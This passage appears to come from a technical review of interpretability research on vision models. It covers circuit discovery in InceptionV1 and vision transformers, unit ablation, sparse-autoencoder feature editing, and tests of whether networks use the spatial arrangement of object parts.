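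Changing the activity gives more direct evidence. Bağcı and colleagues inserted their subunits into LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures in words, and suppressed those that most supported answering "yes" to a question such as whether the picture contained a cake. The caption then no longer mentioned the cake, and it kept more of the other objects than when they suppressed original units or sparse-autoencoder entries. The model evidently uses something that these subunits separate, although the experiment tested for whole objects such as the cake and not for their parts.

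By these standards, the evidence is strong that the missing curve detectors belong to InceptionV1, since they complete a known family and respond to drawings as its other members do. The evidence for the double-curve feature is weak, because the feature shrank when Gorton changed the penalty. A wheel feature would be convincing if it appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, responded to the wheels of several vehicles, and affected later car and bicycle units separately from the features for whole vehicles.

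## Circuits traced automatically, mainly in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, image patches affect each other only through attention, and the attention weights change with every picture. The model therefore has no fixed grid of weights that shows how a wheel feature affects a later car feature.

A simplified calculation shows how position can still matter. Let the vector of patch $i$ be the sum of its content $c_i$ and its position embedding $p_i$, and let the matrix $M$ combine one head's query and key weights. The match between patches $i$ and $j$ is then

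$$(c_i+p_i)^{\top}M(c_j+p_j)=c_i^{\top}Mc_j+c_i^{\top}Mp_j+p_i^{\top}Mc_j+p_i^{\top}Mp_j$$

Only the last term is the same for every picture. If it is large whenever patch $j$ lies just below patch $i$, the head tends to bring information up from the patch below, much as one cell of a convolutional filter does. The network could use such a head to detect a window above a wheel. It could also form features such as "wheel near the bottom" and "window near the top" and add them together in a later layer. It is hard to tell from the weights which of these happens, because after the first layer content and position are mixed in the same vectors. Researchers therefore run the model on pictures, measure how much each component affects the result, and use a program to search for the important ones.

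### A program finds the car circuit

This approach to vision models started with convolutional networks. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, take a set of pictures of one thing and score every pair of units in neighbouring layers. For an earlier unit $m$ and a later unit $n$, the score is the average over the pictures of

$$|a_m|\,\frac{\partial\lVert a_n\rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

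The score is high only if the earlier unit is active and a small change in it would alter the later one. The program keeps a fixed number of units per layer and sweeps back and forth through the layers, revising which units it keeps until the selection stops changing.

Using 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, the program found every unit in the InceptionV1 car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand, including the window, wheel and body detectors, along with several more car units. This supports the hand-traced circuit with a different kind of evidence, since the earlier work relied on the weights and the program's scores depend on how the units behave on photographs of cars.

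Rajaram and colleagues then made a dataset called CatFish, in which each picture shows objects from two ImageNet categories on a plain background and is labeled with the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 20 such pairs and looked for a circuit for each single object. When they blocked the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it became about equally likely to choose any pair that included a loafer. The circuits for pairs consisted largely of units from the two single-object circuits. Five units across three layers were in both the "tabby-pajama" and "tabby-joystick" circuits.

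This is good evidence that the network assembles its answers from reusable detectors, although the task was designed to encourage that. The experiment doesn't test whether the network represents arrangement, because the label depends on which two objects appear and not on where the objects are. Units like toy unit B, which only counts parts, would be enough. The experiment also casts some doubt on using weights to judge which units matter, since blocking the units with the largest weights hardly changed accuracy, while blocking the units the program chose changed it a great deal.

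Other methods map more of the network at once. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) finds concepts in every layer for one class, such as tow trucks, and the connections between them. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) extracts several circuits from a single picture, because one circuit for a whole class merges everything its pictures have in common. It extracted 17 from a photograph of a scoreboard, including circuits for flags, a clock and the sky.

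Kwon and colleagues connect two units if switching off the earlier one lowers the later one's activation and the two share enough of the images that activate them most. The second condition removes accidental links, but it may also remove links from parts to wholes. For example, a wheel unit that responds most to bicycles shares few top images with a car unit, even if the car unit depends on it. One published circuit runs from blue tones to blue scales to blue patterns on decorative objects. This circuit shows a single property becoming more specific, with no separate parts being joined.

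### Activation patching and its shortcut

Activation patching measures influence directly. A researcher runs the model on a picture, replaces one component's activation with its value from another picture, and records how the output changes. The drawback is that every component needs its own run. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, compare this with attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the change from the gradient. If $u$ is the original activation, $u'$ the replacement and $m$ the output, then

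$$m(u)-m(u')\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all components together.

The estimate assumes the output changes linearly with the feature's value, so it fails where the response levels off. Suppose $m=\min(u,1)$ and a wheel feature has the value $u=2$. Replacing it with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a post about language models, describes this fault and a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from $u'$ to $u$. Here the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the true effect.

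### Sparse features in every layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a form of attribution patching to trace circuits of sparse features through three transformers: DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. They labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

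In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people with no background in the field both rated the features as easier to interpret than single units in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some seemed to respond to the space between two objects or to vanishing points. The space between objects is a spatial relation, so features for relations, which matter for compositional structure, may be the hardest for people to name.

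The labels progress from colours and lines to objects, as they do in convolutional networks. The early features depend on how the image is divided into patches. One detects L-shaped corners but stays inactive when a corner is split between patches. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many animals, so at least some features detect parts. The labels can't show how many, because the category "object" includes both a dog and a dog's nose.

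### Building the circuit

The residual replacement model is a graph whose nodes are these features. Each layer also has an error node, which holds whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. To estimate how much a feature $u$ contributes to a class through a feature $d$ in the next layer, the researchers calculate

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

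Here $m$ is the model's score for the class minus its average score over all classes, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation across the dataset. Suppose a wheel feature is 3 above its median, raising it by 1 raises a freight-car feature by 0.5, and raising the freight-car feature by 1 raises the class score by 2. The importance of the connection between the two features is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

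The program starts in the last layer and selects the $k$ features that matter most for the class. In the layer before, it selects the $k$ features with the most important connections to those already selected, and so on back to the first layer. Earlier methods for language models ranked each feature by its connections to all later features, including ones outside the circuit. The researchers also adjusted the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

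An image with 196 patches has 196² = 38,416 ordered pairs of patches, and each pair could have its own connection between the same two features. To keep the graph small, the residual replacement model adds these connections up into a single number.

The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing the class score with only the circuit $C$ left running to the score of the full model $G$ and of an empty circuit:

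$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

They did this for 1,500 ImageNet images and took the area under the curve to average over circuit sizes, from no features to all of them.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, earlier selection rule and raw gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, new rule and corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
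| Units, new rule and corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Feature circuits clearly do better than unit circuits, but the comparison probably overstates the gap. The units here seem to be coordinates of the residual stream, since the autoencoders rewrite those, and units inside the feed-forward blocks might do better. The 94.1% faithfulness is an average that includes much larger circuits than those in the paper's diagrams, which show three features per layer, so it doesn't apply to the diagrams themselves.

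High faithfulness means that the selected features are enough to produce the class score, but it does not show that features in earlier layers produce those in later ones. To test this, the researchers switched off a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activations of its later features fell. The average reduction was about 54% in all three models, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The researchers also reimplemented the method of Rajaram and colleagues for the same features. It scored as well or slightly better on this measure (55% to 57%), but its faithfulness was only 37% to 56%. That method selects features for their effect on the next layer, regardless of their effect on the final answer.

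Some connections in such a circuit carry a feature from one layer to the next through the residual stream, rather than combining parts into a whole. In the ViT's circuit for a Granny Smith apple, most of the strongest connections join features with similar directions in successive layers. Green-colour features run through layers 0 to 5, features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and become features for round fruit, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9. The circuit has a better candidate for a real combination between layers 3 and 4, where two features have similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a later feature individually and 0.62 together.

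### Curves and positions

The same method can explain a feature instead of a class if $m$ is the feature's own activation. The researchers applied it to a layer-3 feature in the ViT that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line feature in layer 1, which feeds a curve feature in layer 2. Curve and line features then combine in the layer-3 feature. InceptionV1's curve circuits follow the same order. The researchers also found similar circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP.

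The resemblance is informative about universality because the architectures are so different, but it is less informative about arrangement. In InceptionV1, the weights show that the pieces of a curve must lie along an arc, whereas the transformer's circuit shows only that line features contribute to the curve detectors. The researchers had also tested these detectors with drawings in which each arc fitted inside one patch. Layout within a patch is easy for a transformer to detect because the matrix that reads in the patch has a separate weight for every pixel. That matrix can't capture the layout of a car's window and wheel, which usually lie in different patches.

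Some features in the early layers are position features, which respond to one row, column or patch, whatever the picture shows. Together they cover the whole grid. In deeper layers, position features become more diffuse. One circuit in the ViT combines narrow position features into a broader one, which contributes to a feature for the left side of an object. In CLIP, a feature for the bottom of the picture and a feature for objects both feed a feature for background at the bottom. This is direct evidence that transformers combine content with position, as the toy grids for upright and inverted cars did by multiplying a part by its place.

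The "left side of an object" feature could be especially important because it would represent position relative to the object rather than the picture. However, the main object in ImageNet photographs tends to be near the middle, so its left side is usually also left of centre in the picture. The position features in the circuit suggest that the model partly relies on this. Moving an object to the right-hand edge and checking whether the feature still activates on its left side would help to distinguish these two kinds of position. The circuit also includes an error node, so part of the computation has no label.

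### Graffiti, containers and wheels

The ViT's circuit for freight cars comes closest to building a whole from its parts. A freight-car feature in layer 10 takes input from three layer 9 features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti isn't a structural part of a freight car, but it often appears on the freight cars in ImageNet.

The researchers treated it as a spurious feature and switched it off. They did the same for one feature in each of six other classes, including bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas and water jets for fireboats. They measured how well the class scores separated pictures of the real object from pictures that had only the misleading feature, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that examines each class's whole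 training set reached 0.917. The researchers had chosen each feature from the circuit of a single picture, so the improvement suggests that these features also matter for other pictures of the class.

The experiment confirms that the model uses features like graffiti, but nobody switched off the wheel feature, so its role wasn't tested. A circuit also can't by itself identify an object's parts, because the method gives graffiti, wheels and containers the same kind of connection to "freight car". A person has to recognise that only the wheels and containers belong to the object's structure. If the model has stored anything about how freight cars are built, it has stored it in the same form as the association with graffiti.

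Other circuits combine more conventional features. Features for a handle and a body feed the ViT's teapot class. The circuit for tabby cats combines features for stripes, fur and a cat face, and the cat-face feature is itself fed by features for whiskers and an eye. Some features also appear in more than one circuit. In DINOv2, the same two animal-eye features, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5, appear in the circuits for a hare and a goose. In CLIP, a single feature for buttons appears in the circuits for a mobile phone and an oscilloscope. These are only a few examples, but they show the kind of recurrence that the reuse half of the binding-and-reuse test requires.

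The importance scores don't show whether a whole needs all its parts. Toy unit A adds up two wheels and a window and subtracts 2. For an upright car, each part has a gradient of 1 and a value of 1, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 3 although the output is 1, because they don't include the −2. That threshold is the reason the unit needs all three parts. A unit that added the parts without a threshold would give each of them the same score. The researchers' gradient method has a term for such constants, but they left it out of their main analysis. Their circuit is therefore compatible with a freight-car feature that needs both wheels and a container, and with one that responds to either.

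### What averaging over patches hides

Adding up contributions across patches removes most of the information about layout. Suppose a car feature rises by 1 for a wheel below it and falls by 1 for a wheel above it. For an upright car, the wheel's total contribution is +1, the same as for a car feature that rises by 1 for a wheel anywhere. In a picture with one wheel below and another above, the contributions cancel and the total is 0. The wheel would then drop out of the circuit, although the model relies heavily on its position.

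So the freight-car circuit shows that wheels contribute, but not that they have to be at the bottom. The researchers accept that some interactions between patches may be important and leave them for later work. They also note that their method captures attention only indirectly, through gradients. Attention is the operation that would relate a wheel in one patch to a container in another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of methods for finding circuits in language models. Existing methods assume that a component matters equally at every position in the text, so they miss interactions between positions.

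Changing the type of feature doesn't solve this problem. Several recent studies replace sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations at one point, with transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward block's output from its input. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), they do this because autoencoders don't cleanly expose causal relations between features. A transcoder's features stand in for part of the computation, so the connections between them are better candidates for steps the model actually performs.

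*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract ideas, such as anger shown by fire and a face. Colour and shape features dominated the early layers, and the share of object features grew with depth. In CLIP, adding strong noise to the paths that carried half of the measured contribution cut the probability of the correct label to about a seventh, while noise on random paths reduced it far less. But Ding and colleagues also average over patches, so their circuits can't show where in the icon the fire has to be.

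Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, attribute feed-forward outputs to whole layers. In CLIP, the output for an ordinary patch came mostly from features of the same layer, while the output for the class token drew on many earlier layers. If the class token collects evidence about parts over several layers, a method that traces only ordinary patches could miss some of the steps that combine those parts. This is a guess, because their analysis doesn't name any parts.

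### Following the connections

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, trace the connections between components instead of the features. In their method, Vi-CD, the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each node's input is a sum of the earlier nodes' contributions, so a program can replace one contribution without changing the others.

The replacements come from a second picture. For a photograph $x$ of a zebra, a segmentation model outlines the zebra and another model paints plausible background over it, which gives the picture $\tilde x$. If $r_u$ is the contribution of node $u$, the input to a later node $v$ is

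$$\text{in}_v=\sum_u\big[\,i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The program tries the connections in turn. If replacing one with its zebra-free version hardly lowers the zebra score, the program removes it from the circuit for good. This is activation patching in full, without the gradient shortcut, and it is correspondingly slow.

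All heads in a layer share one input node, which reduces the number of connections to about 2,000 in a ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for single classes that kept fewer than 10% of these connections, or about 200, and still classified pictures of the class almost perfectly. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

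These figures need careful reading because the other 90% of the connections still carry activity from the painted-over picture. The model therefore keeps its information about the background, and the circuit only has to supply the evidence for the object. The main accuracy figure also covers only pictures of the target class, so a circuit that made the model answer "zebra" to everything would score perfectly.

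Żukowska and colleagues ran a better check by merging the circuits of two classes and testing whether the result could tell pictures of those classes apart. It could do so without further training. When they searched for a circuit that distinguishes the two classes directly, most of its connections were already in the separate class circuits. They call this compositional structure, but it combines classes rather than parts of a whole. For example, a merged circuit for churches and golf balls recognises either one.

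Circuits for related classes also share connections. The circuits for two corgi breeds have more in common with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which most resembles the circuits for rifles. Revolvers and rifles both have barrels and triggers, so the overlap might come from shared part detectors. It might equally come from the texture of metal, and there is no way to tell without labels on the nodes.

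Repeated searches for the same class, using different samples of pictures, gave circuits that overlapped with an IoU between 0.6 and 0.8. Redundancy could explain the differences. If two heads carry the same evidence, the program can remove either one but must then keep the other, and small differences between samples may determine which one it keeps. Żukowska and colleagues found that connections from attention heads were the least stable in both models they tested. One would need to identify these connections reliably to learn how a transformer relates parts in different patches.

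The painted-over pictures suppress one kind of error seen in the freight-car circuit. A habitat such as eucalyptus stays in both versions, so connections that carry only habitat information drop out. But graffiti disappears with the freight car it covers, so Vi-CD would still count it as evidence for the object.

### The four tests

The methods have complementary gaps, as a comparison of their results on the four tests shows.

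| Test | Cross-layer attribution | Residual replacement model | Vi-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Finds window and wheel units | Finds features for wheels, handles, eyes and other parts | Doesn't label its nodes |
| Assembly | Blocking an object's circuit removes it from the answer | Part features contribute to wholes, alongside spurious ones | Finds where object evidence flows, but not whether it concerns parts |
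| Arrangement | Not tested, and irrelevant to CatFish labels | Finds position features, but adds up the patches | Not tested |
| Binding and reuse | Pairs share units for single objects | Some part features recur across classes | Related classes share connections |

None of these studies tests binding. A circuit for a car parked beside a truck would include a wheel feature, but the methods don't trace which vehicle a particular wheel counts towards.

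The arrangement of parts would be easier to study, because Vi-CD works with any pair of pictures that differ in one respect. If the second picture showed the same car with its wheels and windows swapped, both pictures would contain the same parts, and the search would keep mainly the connections that carry information about layout. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining the connections they find with an analysis of the units inside them. If such a search used part features as nodes and kept the patches separate, it could show whether a wheel's contribution to "car" depends on where the wheel is.

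## Removing units and editing connections

If a unit labelled "wheel" helps a network recognise vehicles, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising vehicles but not birds. Unlike a label or an optimised picture, this test, called ablation, can show that a network uses a part detector.

### A ski resort without snow

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They first labelled the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by network dissection, with outlines drawn by a segmentation model. The units matched 51 kinds of object but only 22 kinds of part. To remove a unit, they set its output to zero at every location and left the rest of the network unchanged.

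They ranked the units separately for each scene. For ski resorts, they removed each unit in turn and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. The four units whose removal lowered accuracy the most were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the scores below on new ones, so the scores don't just reflect units that happened to matter for the training pictures.

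| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts left the network barely able to recognise them, but hardly changed its accuracy over all scenes. With only those 20 units left, the network could still recognise ski resorts but few other scenes. Results were similar for the other scenes. Removing a scene's top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

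Bau and colleagues also altered a ski-resort photograph, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The alteration affected the same units, lowering activity in those for snow, mountains, houses and trees and raising it in those for beds, heads and sofas.

This is good evidence that the network assembles scenes from objects. It says less about how the network assembles objects from their parts.

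### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave each unit a score for class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average response to all the others. A unit that responds to a single class scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. Morcos and colleagues then removed units from three networks and recorded how much the overall error rose. Removing highly selective units raised the error no more than removing unselective ones. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it raised the error less. The correlation between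 selectivity and the rise in error was −0.428, although the early layers accounted for most of this. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that the disagreement is largely about what to measure. When they removed a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy on youth hostels, however, fell by 23 percentage points, and on bedrooms by 15. With equally many test pictures per class, the overall drop is just the average of the drops $\Delta_c$ in the $C$ classes:

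$$\Delta_{\text{overall}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Delta_c$$

If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on one of 365 classes and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. Removing a waterfall unit did lower accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and more than half of the units in conv5 each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. A unit's class selectivity predicted the overall drop poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the largest drop in any one class well. Removing random directions in the same layer lowered accuracy on particular classes less than removing units did.

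Class selectivity is also a poor measure of a part detector. Suppose that a wheel unit responds equally to the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and to none of the other eight classes. Its selectivity is

$$\frac{1-\tfrac19}{1+\tfrac19}=0.8$$

while a unit that responds only to cars scores 1. The score therefore counts reuse against a unit. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their results leave open how much part detectors matter.

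Zhou and colleagues removed a wheel unit from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and the three classes whose accuracy fell most were ones where wheels are an important part. In VGG-16, the units that best matched a concept tended to be important for many scenes rather than one. Both findings are evidence that units are reused across classes, but they are not evidence of binding.

### Dropping the right-facing head

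An edit to the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 bears more directly on the structure of an object. According to Olah's slides, removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals facing right. The two-pathway account predicts this error, whereas a jumble detector would still have recognised heads facing either way. In the toy version, the final unit adds the left-facing and right-facing cases, $D=L+R$, so without $R$ it gives 1 for a head facing left and 0 for a head facing right.

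The errors also suggest that the direct connections around the two pathways can't fully replace the missing detector. But the slides give the result in one line, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. How convincing it is depends on whether the model still recognizes left-facing animals as well as before, because an edit that damaged animal recognition in general would also cause errors on right-facing ones.

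Even a clean result would not show whether the arrangement of the parts matters. The detector combines a head, a neck and their relative positions, and removing it removes all three at once.

### An igloo in a corridor

Mu and Andreas changed the image instead of the network. They looked for units that had large weights into a scene class and an odd concept in their formulas, then edited a photograph to exploit that concept. One unit that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

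Mu and Andreas tried the edited pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161). The igloo did not have this effect across the networks, but another edit carried over to many of them. A unit for water that isn't blue supports "swimming hole", and turning the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". They take this consistency as a sign of a bias in the training pictures. It may also mean that the edited picture looks more like a grotto, in which case the igloo is better evidence for the formulas, because few people would have predicted its effect without knowing about that unit.

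The paper presents selected examples and no overall success rate, but it does vary the size and position of the pasted patch. Very small patches did not change the prediction. Larger igloo patches changed it as intended quite reliably, while a cradle meant to change the prediction from street to fire escape worked less often. The cradle probably works through its bars, since cradles and fire escapes both excite the unit for vertical rails. If so, the network treats a part of one object as evidence for another.

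That the igloo works in many positions is no surprise, given how a ResNet ends. It averages each unit's activation map over all $N$ positions before applying the class weights:

$$\text{score}_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac1N\sum_p a_k(p)$$

Moving a unit's activity from one corner to another doesn't change this sum, so any sensitivity to arrangement must come from earlier layers, which these edits weren't designed to test.

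### Editing sparse features

In vision transformers, most recent interventions act on the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, change one entry and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so that nothing else in the activation vector changes:

$$x'=x+(f_i'-f_i)\,d_i$$

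Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP changed the prediction for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature in every patch changed the segmentation labels of an image's sandy areas to "earth" and "water" and left the other areas mostly unchanged. These are individual examples, like the graffiti ablation, and they concern a colour and a material more than a part.

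In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how common such control is. They set one feature at a time to a high value in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 clearly pushed the output towards one word or a few, and about 100 moved all the probability onto a single word. The proportion was similar for ordinary units, so the main advantage of the sparse features is that there are more of them.

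Editing a feature can change a model's prediction without revealing which visual property the feature represents. To show that property, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used a decoder to turn the edited patches back into a picture. When they raised one feature of DINOv3's class token, the cars in the pictures got taller and brighter headlights. The decoder works only on patches, so they raised this feature indirectly by changing the patch features that most influenced it.

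They also checked whether the feature they were trying to change moved in the intended direction. It did in 64.4% of cases when they edited a single patch feature, and in 87.0% when they steered a class-token feature through a group of patch features. The 64.4% rate is low enough that a single edited picture is weak evidence.

Individual features for parts can have surprisingly little effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, after further training on 70 families of aircraft. The eight chosen features included ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma compared switching off a feature at every position with blurring the image around the place where the feature was most active.

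| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blur the region around its peak | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The regions clearly matter, but no single feature accounts for most of the evidence in them. The blur covered up to 9 of the 49 cells in the activation map, enough to hide several parts. Feature splitting may also contribute. One feature responded mainly to the cabin windows of business jets and another to those of airliners, and the landing-gear feature's 50 strongest examples were all Boeing 737s. If several features represent the same part, removing one will understate how much the part matters. When *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) zeroed a group of the most active features in CLIP together, accuracy dropped sharply.

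### Backups and unnatural activity

A backup can hide a detector's role. Suppose two units both detect wheels and a later unit computes $\min(1,\,u_1+u_2)$ from their outputs. With a wheel in view, both detectors output 1, and so does the later unit. Removing either detector doesn't change the later unit's output, but removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who removed only one detector at a time would wrongly conclude that wheels don't affect the later unit.

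Training with dropout can create this kind of redundancy. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet while switching off a random half of the conv5 units in each batch. Removing one conv5 unit then did much less harm to any single class, and fewer units matched human concepts. Removing units from conv4 did more harm than before, so some class-specific information seems to have moved down to conv4.

The opposite error arises when an intervention creates activity that did not occur in training. Later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the missing part. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average values did more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that a ReLU unit that responds to wheels, for example, is often at zero anyway, because most places in most pictures contain no wheel, whereas no photograph produces a faint wheel response that never varies.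 Forcing a feature to a high value in every patch is even more unnatural, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that this may be why some features had only diffuse effects.

### Moving a part instead of removing it

Suppose someone removes the wheel detector from the two toy car units. Unit A, which requires each part in its place, is left with one window, and its sum falls from 1 to −1. Unit B, which only counts parts, is also left with one window and a sum of −1. The ablation gives the same result whether or not a unit has stored the car's layout. Removing a part detector, however carefully done, shows only that the part matters, not that the network represents its relation to the other parts.

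Telling the two units apart requires an intervention that keeps the wheel activity and changes only its position in the input to the car unit. In a convolutional network, a researcher could record the activation maps for an upright car, shift the wheel map up until its peaks lie where the windows are, and recompute the car unit with all its other inputs held at their recorded values. This keeps the amount of wheel activity the same and uses only values that the wheel unit produced.

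Let a misplaced part count as $\alpha$, as in the series of units between A and B. Before the ReLU, the sum for an upright car is 1. Removing the two wheels lowers it by 2, and moving them lowers it by $2(1-\alpha)$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\text{fall after moving}}{\text{fall after removing}}=1-\alpha$$

This is the share of the wheels' contribution that depends on their position. It is 1 for unit A and 0 for unit B. The sum must be read before the ReLU because a strict layout and a fairly loose one can both give 0 after it. As a control, the researcher could move the wheels a short way along the bottom of the car. This should have little effect if the unit tolerates cars of different lengths.

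Instead of removing InceptionV1's head-and-neck detector, a researcher could edit its weights by moving the positive weights for the head to the other side of the grid. If the detector depends on the head's position, it should then respond less to ordinary right-facing animals and more to a picture with the head pasted on the wrong side of the neck.

For a transformer, the corresponding edit takes a wheel feature out of patch $p$ and puts it into patch $q$:

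$$h_p'=h_p-f\,d_{\text{wheel}},\qquad h_q'=h_q+f\,d_{\text{wheel}}$$

The interventions on sparse features described above don't do this. They change a feature in all patches or in those where it is already active. The edit would also be harder to interpret than in a convolutional network, because where a feature is active is a less reliable guide to what caused it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced features in CLIP back to the patches that caused them. In one late layer, about 14% of the features they inspected were most active away from those patches. A feature for a roaring face needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, which is evidence that it combines parts, but not that the parts must be in their usual places. Moving such a feature might not change where the network treats the face as being.

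The closest published experiment uses a network that generates pictures instead of recognising them. Bau and colleagues studied a generator trained on photographs of churches and found 20 units associated with doors. They switched these units on at the same strength in different places and measured how many door pixels appeared. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially over an existing window, in a size and style that suited the spot, but almost never in trees or the sky. Only the position of the activity changed, so the effect of the door units depends on what surrounds them. It might depend only on nearby wall texture. If doors appeared more easily at the foot of a wall than just under the roof, that would be evidence of a stored layout.

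## Testing whether models use the arrangement and grouping of parts

Researchers can test whether a model uses the arrangement of parts by rearranging an image and checking whether the model's answer changes. This is easier than moving a wheel feature inside the network, which requires finding the feature first, and the same images can test dozens of models. These experiments measure how much an answer depends on layout, but they don't identify the units responsible.

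### Recognition without layout

A network can do well on ImageNet while ignoring how the pieces of a picture fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 in which each unit sees only a small patch. It works out the evidence $e_c$ for class $c$ in each of $N$ overlapping patches and takes the average:

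$$\text{score}_c=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}e_c(\text{patch }p)$$

The order of the patches has no effect on this average. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, BagNet's top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of pictures. Patches of 17 × 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. BagNet is in effect a large-scale version of toy unit B, since it counts wheels and windows without recording where they are.

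Brendel and Bethge suggest that better fine-tuning, more than a different strategy, is why deep networks overtook older methods that counted local features. BagNet's accuracy shows that learning the layout of parts improves performance on ImageNet only a little. But InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, which has a separate layout for each pose, suggests that a network can learn more than its task requires.

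*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) reports experiments on images whose shape and texture conflict. The experiments used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified the image as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and a lemur and a black swan ranked next. People nearly always name the shape in such pictures. The same architecture came to rely on shape when it was trained on a repainted version of ImageNet.

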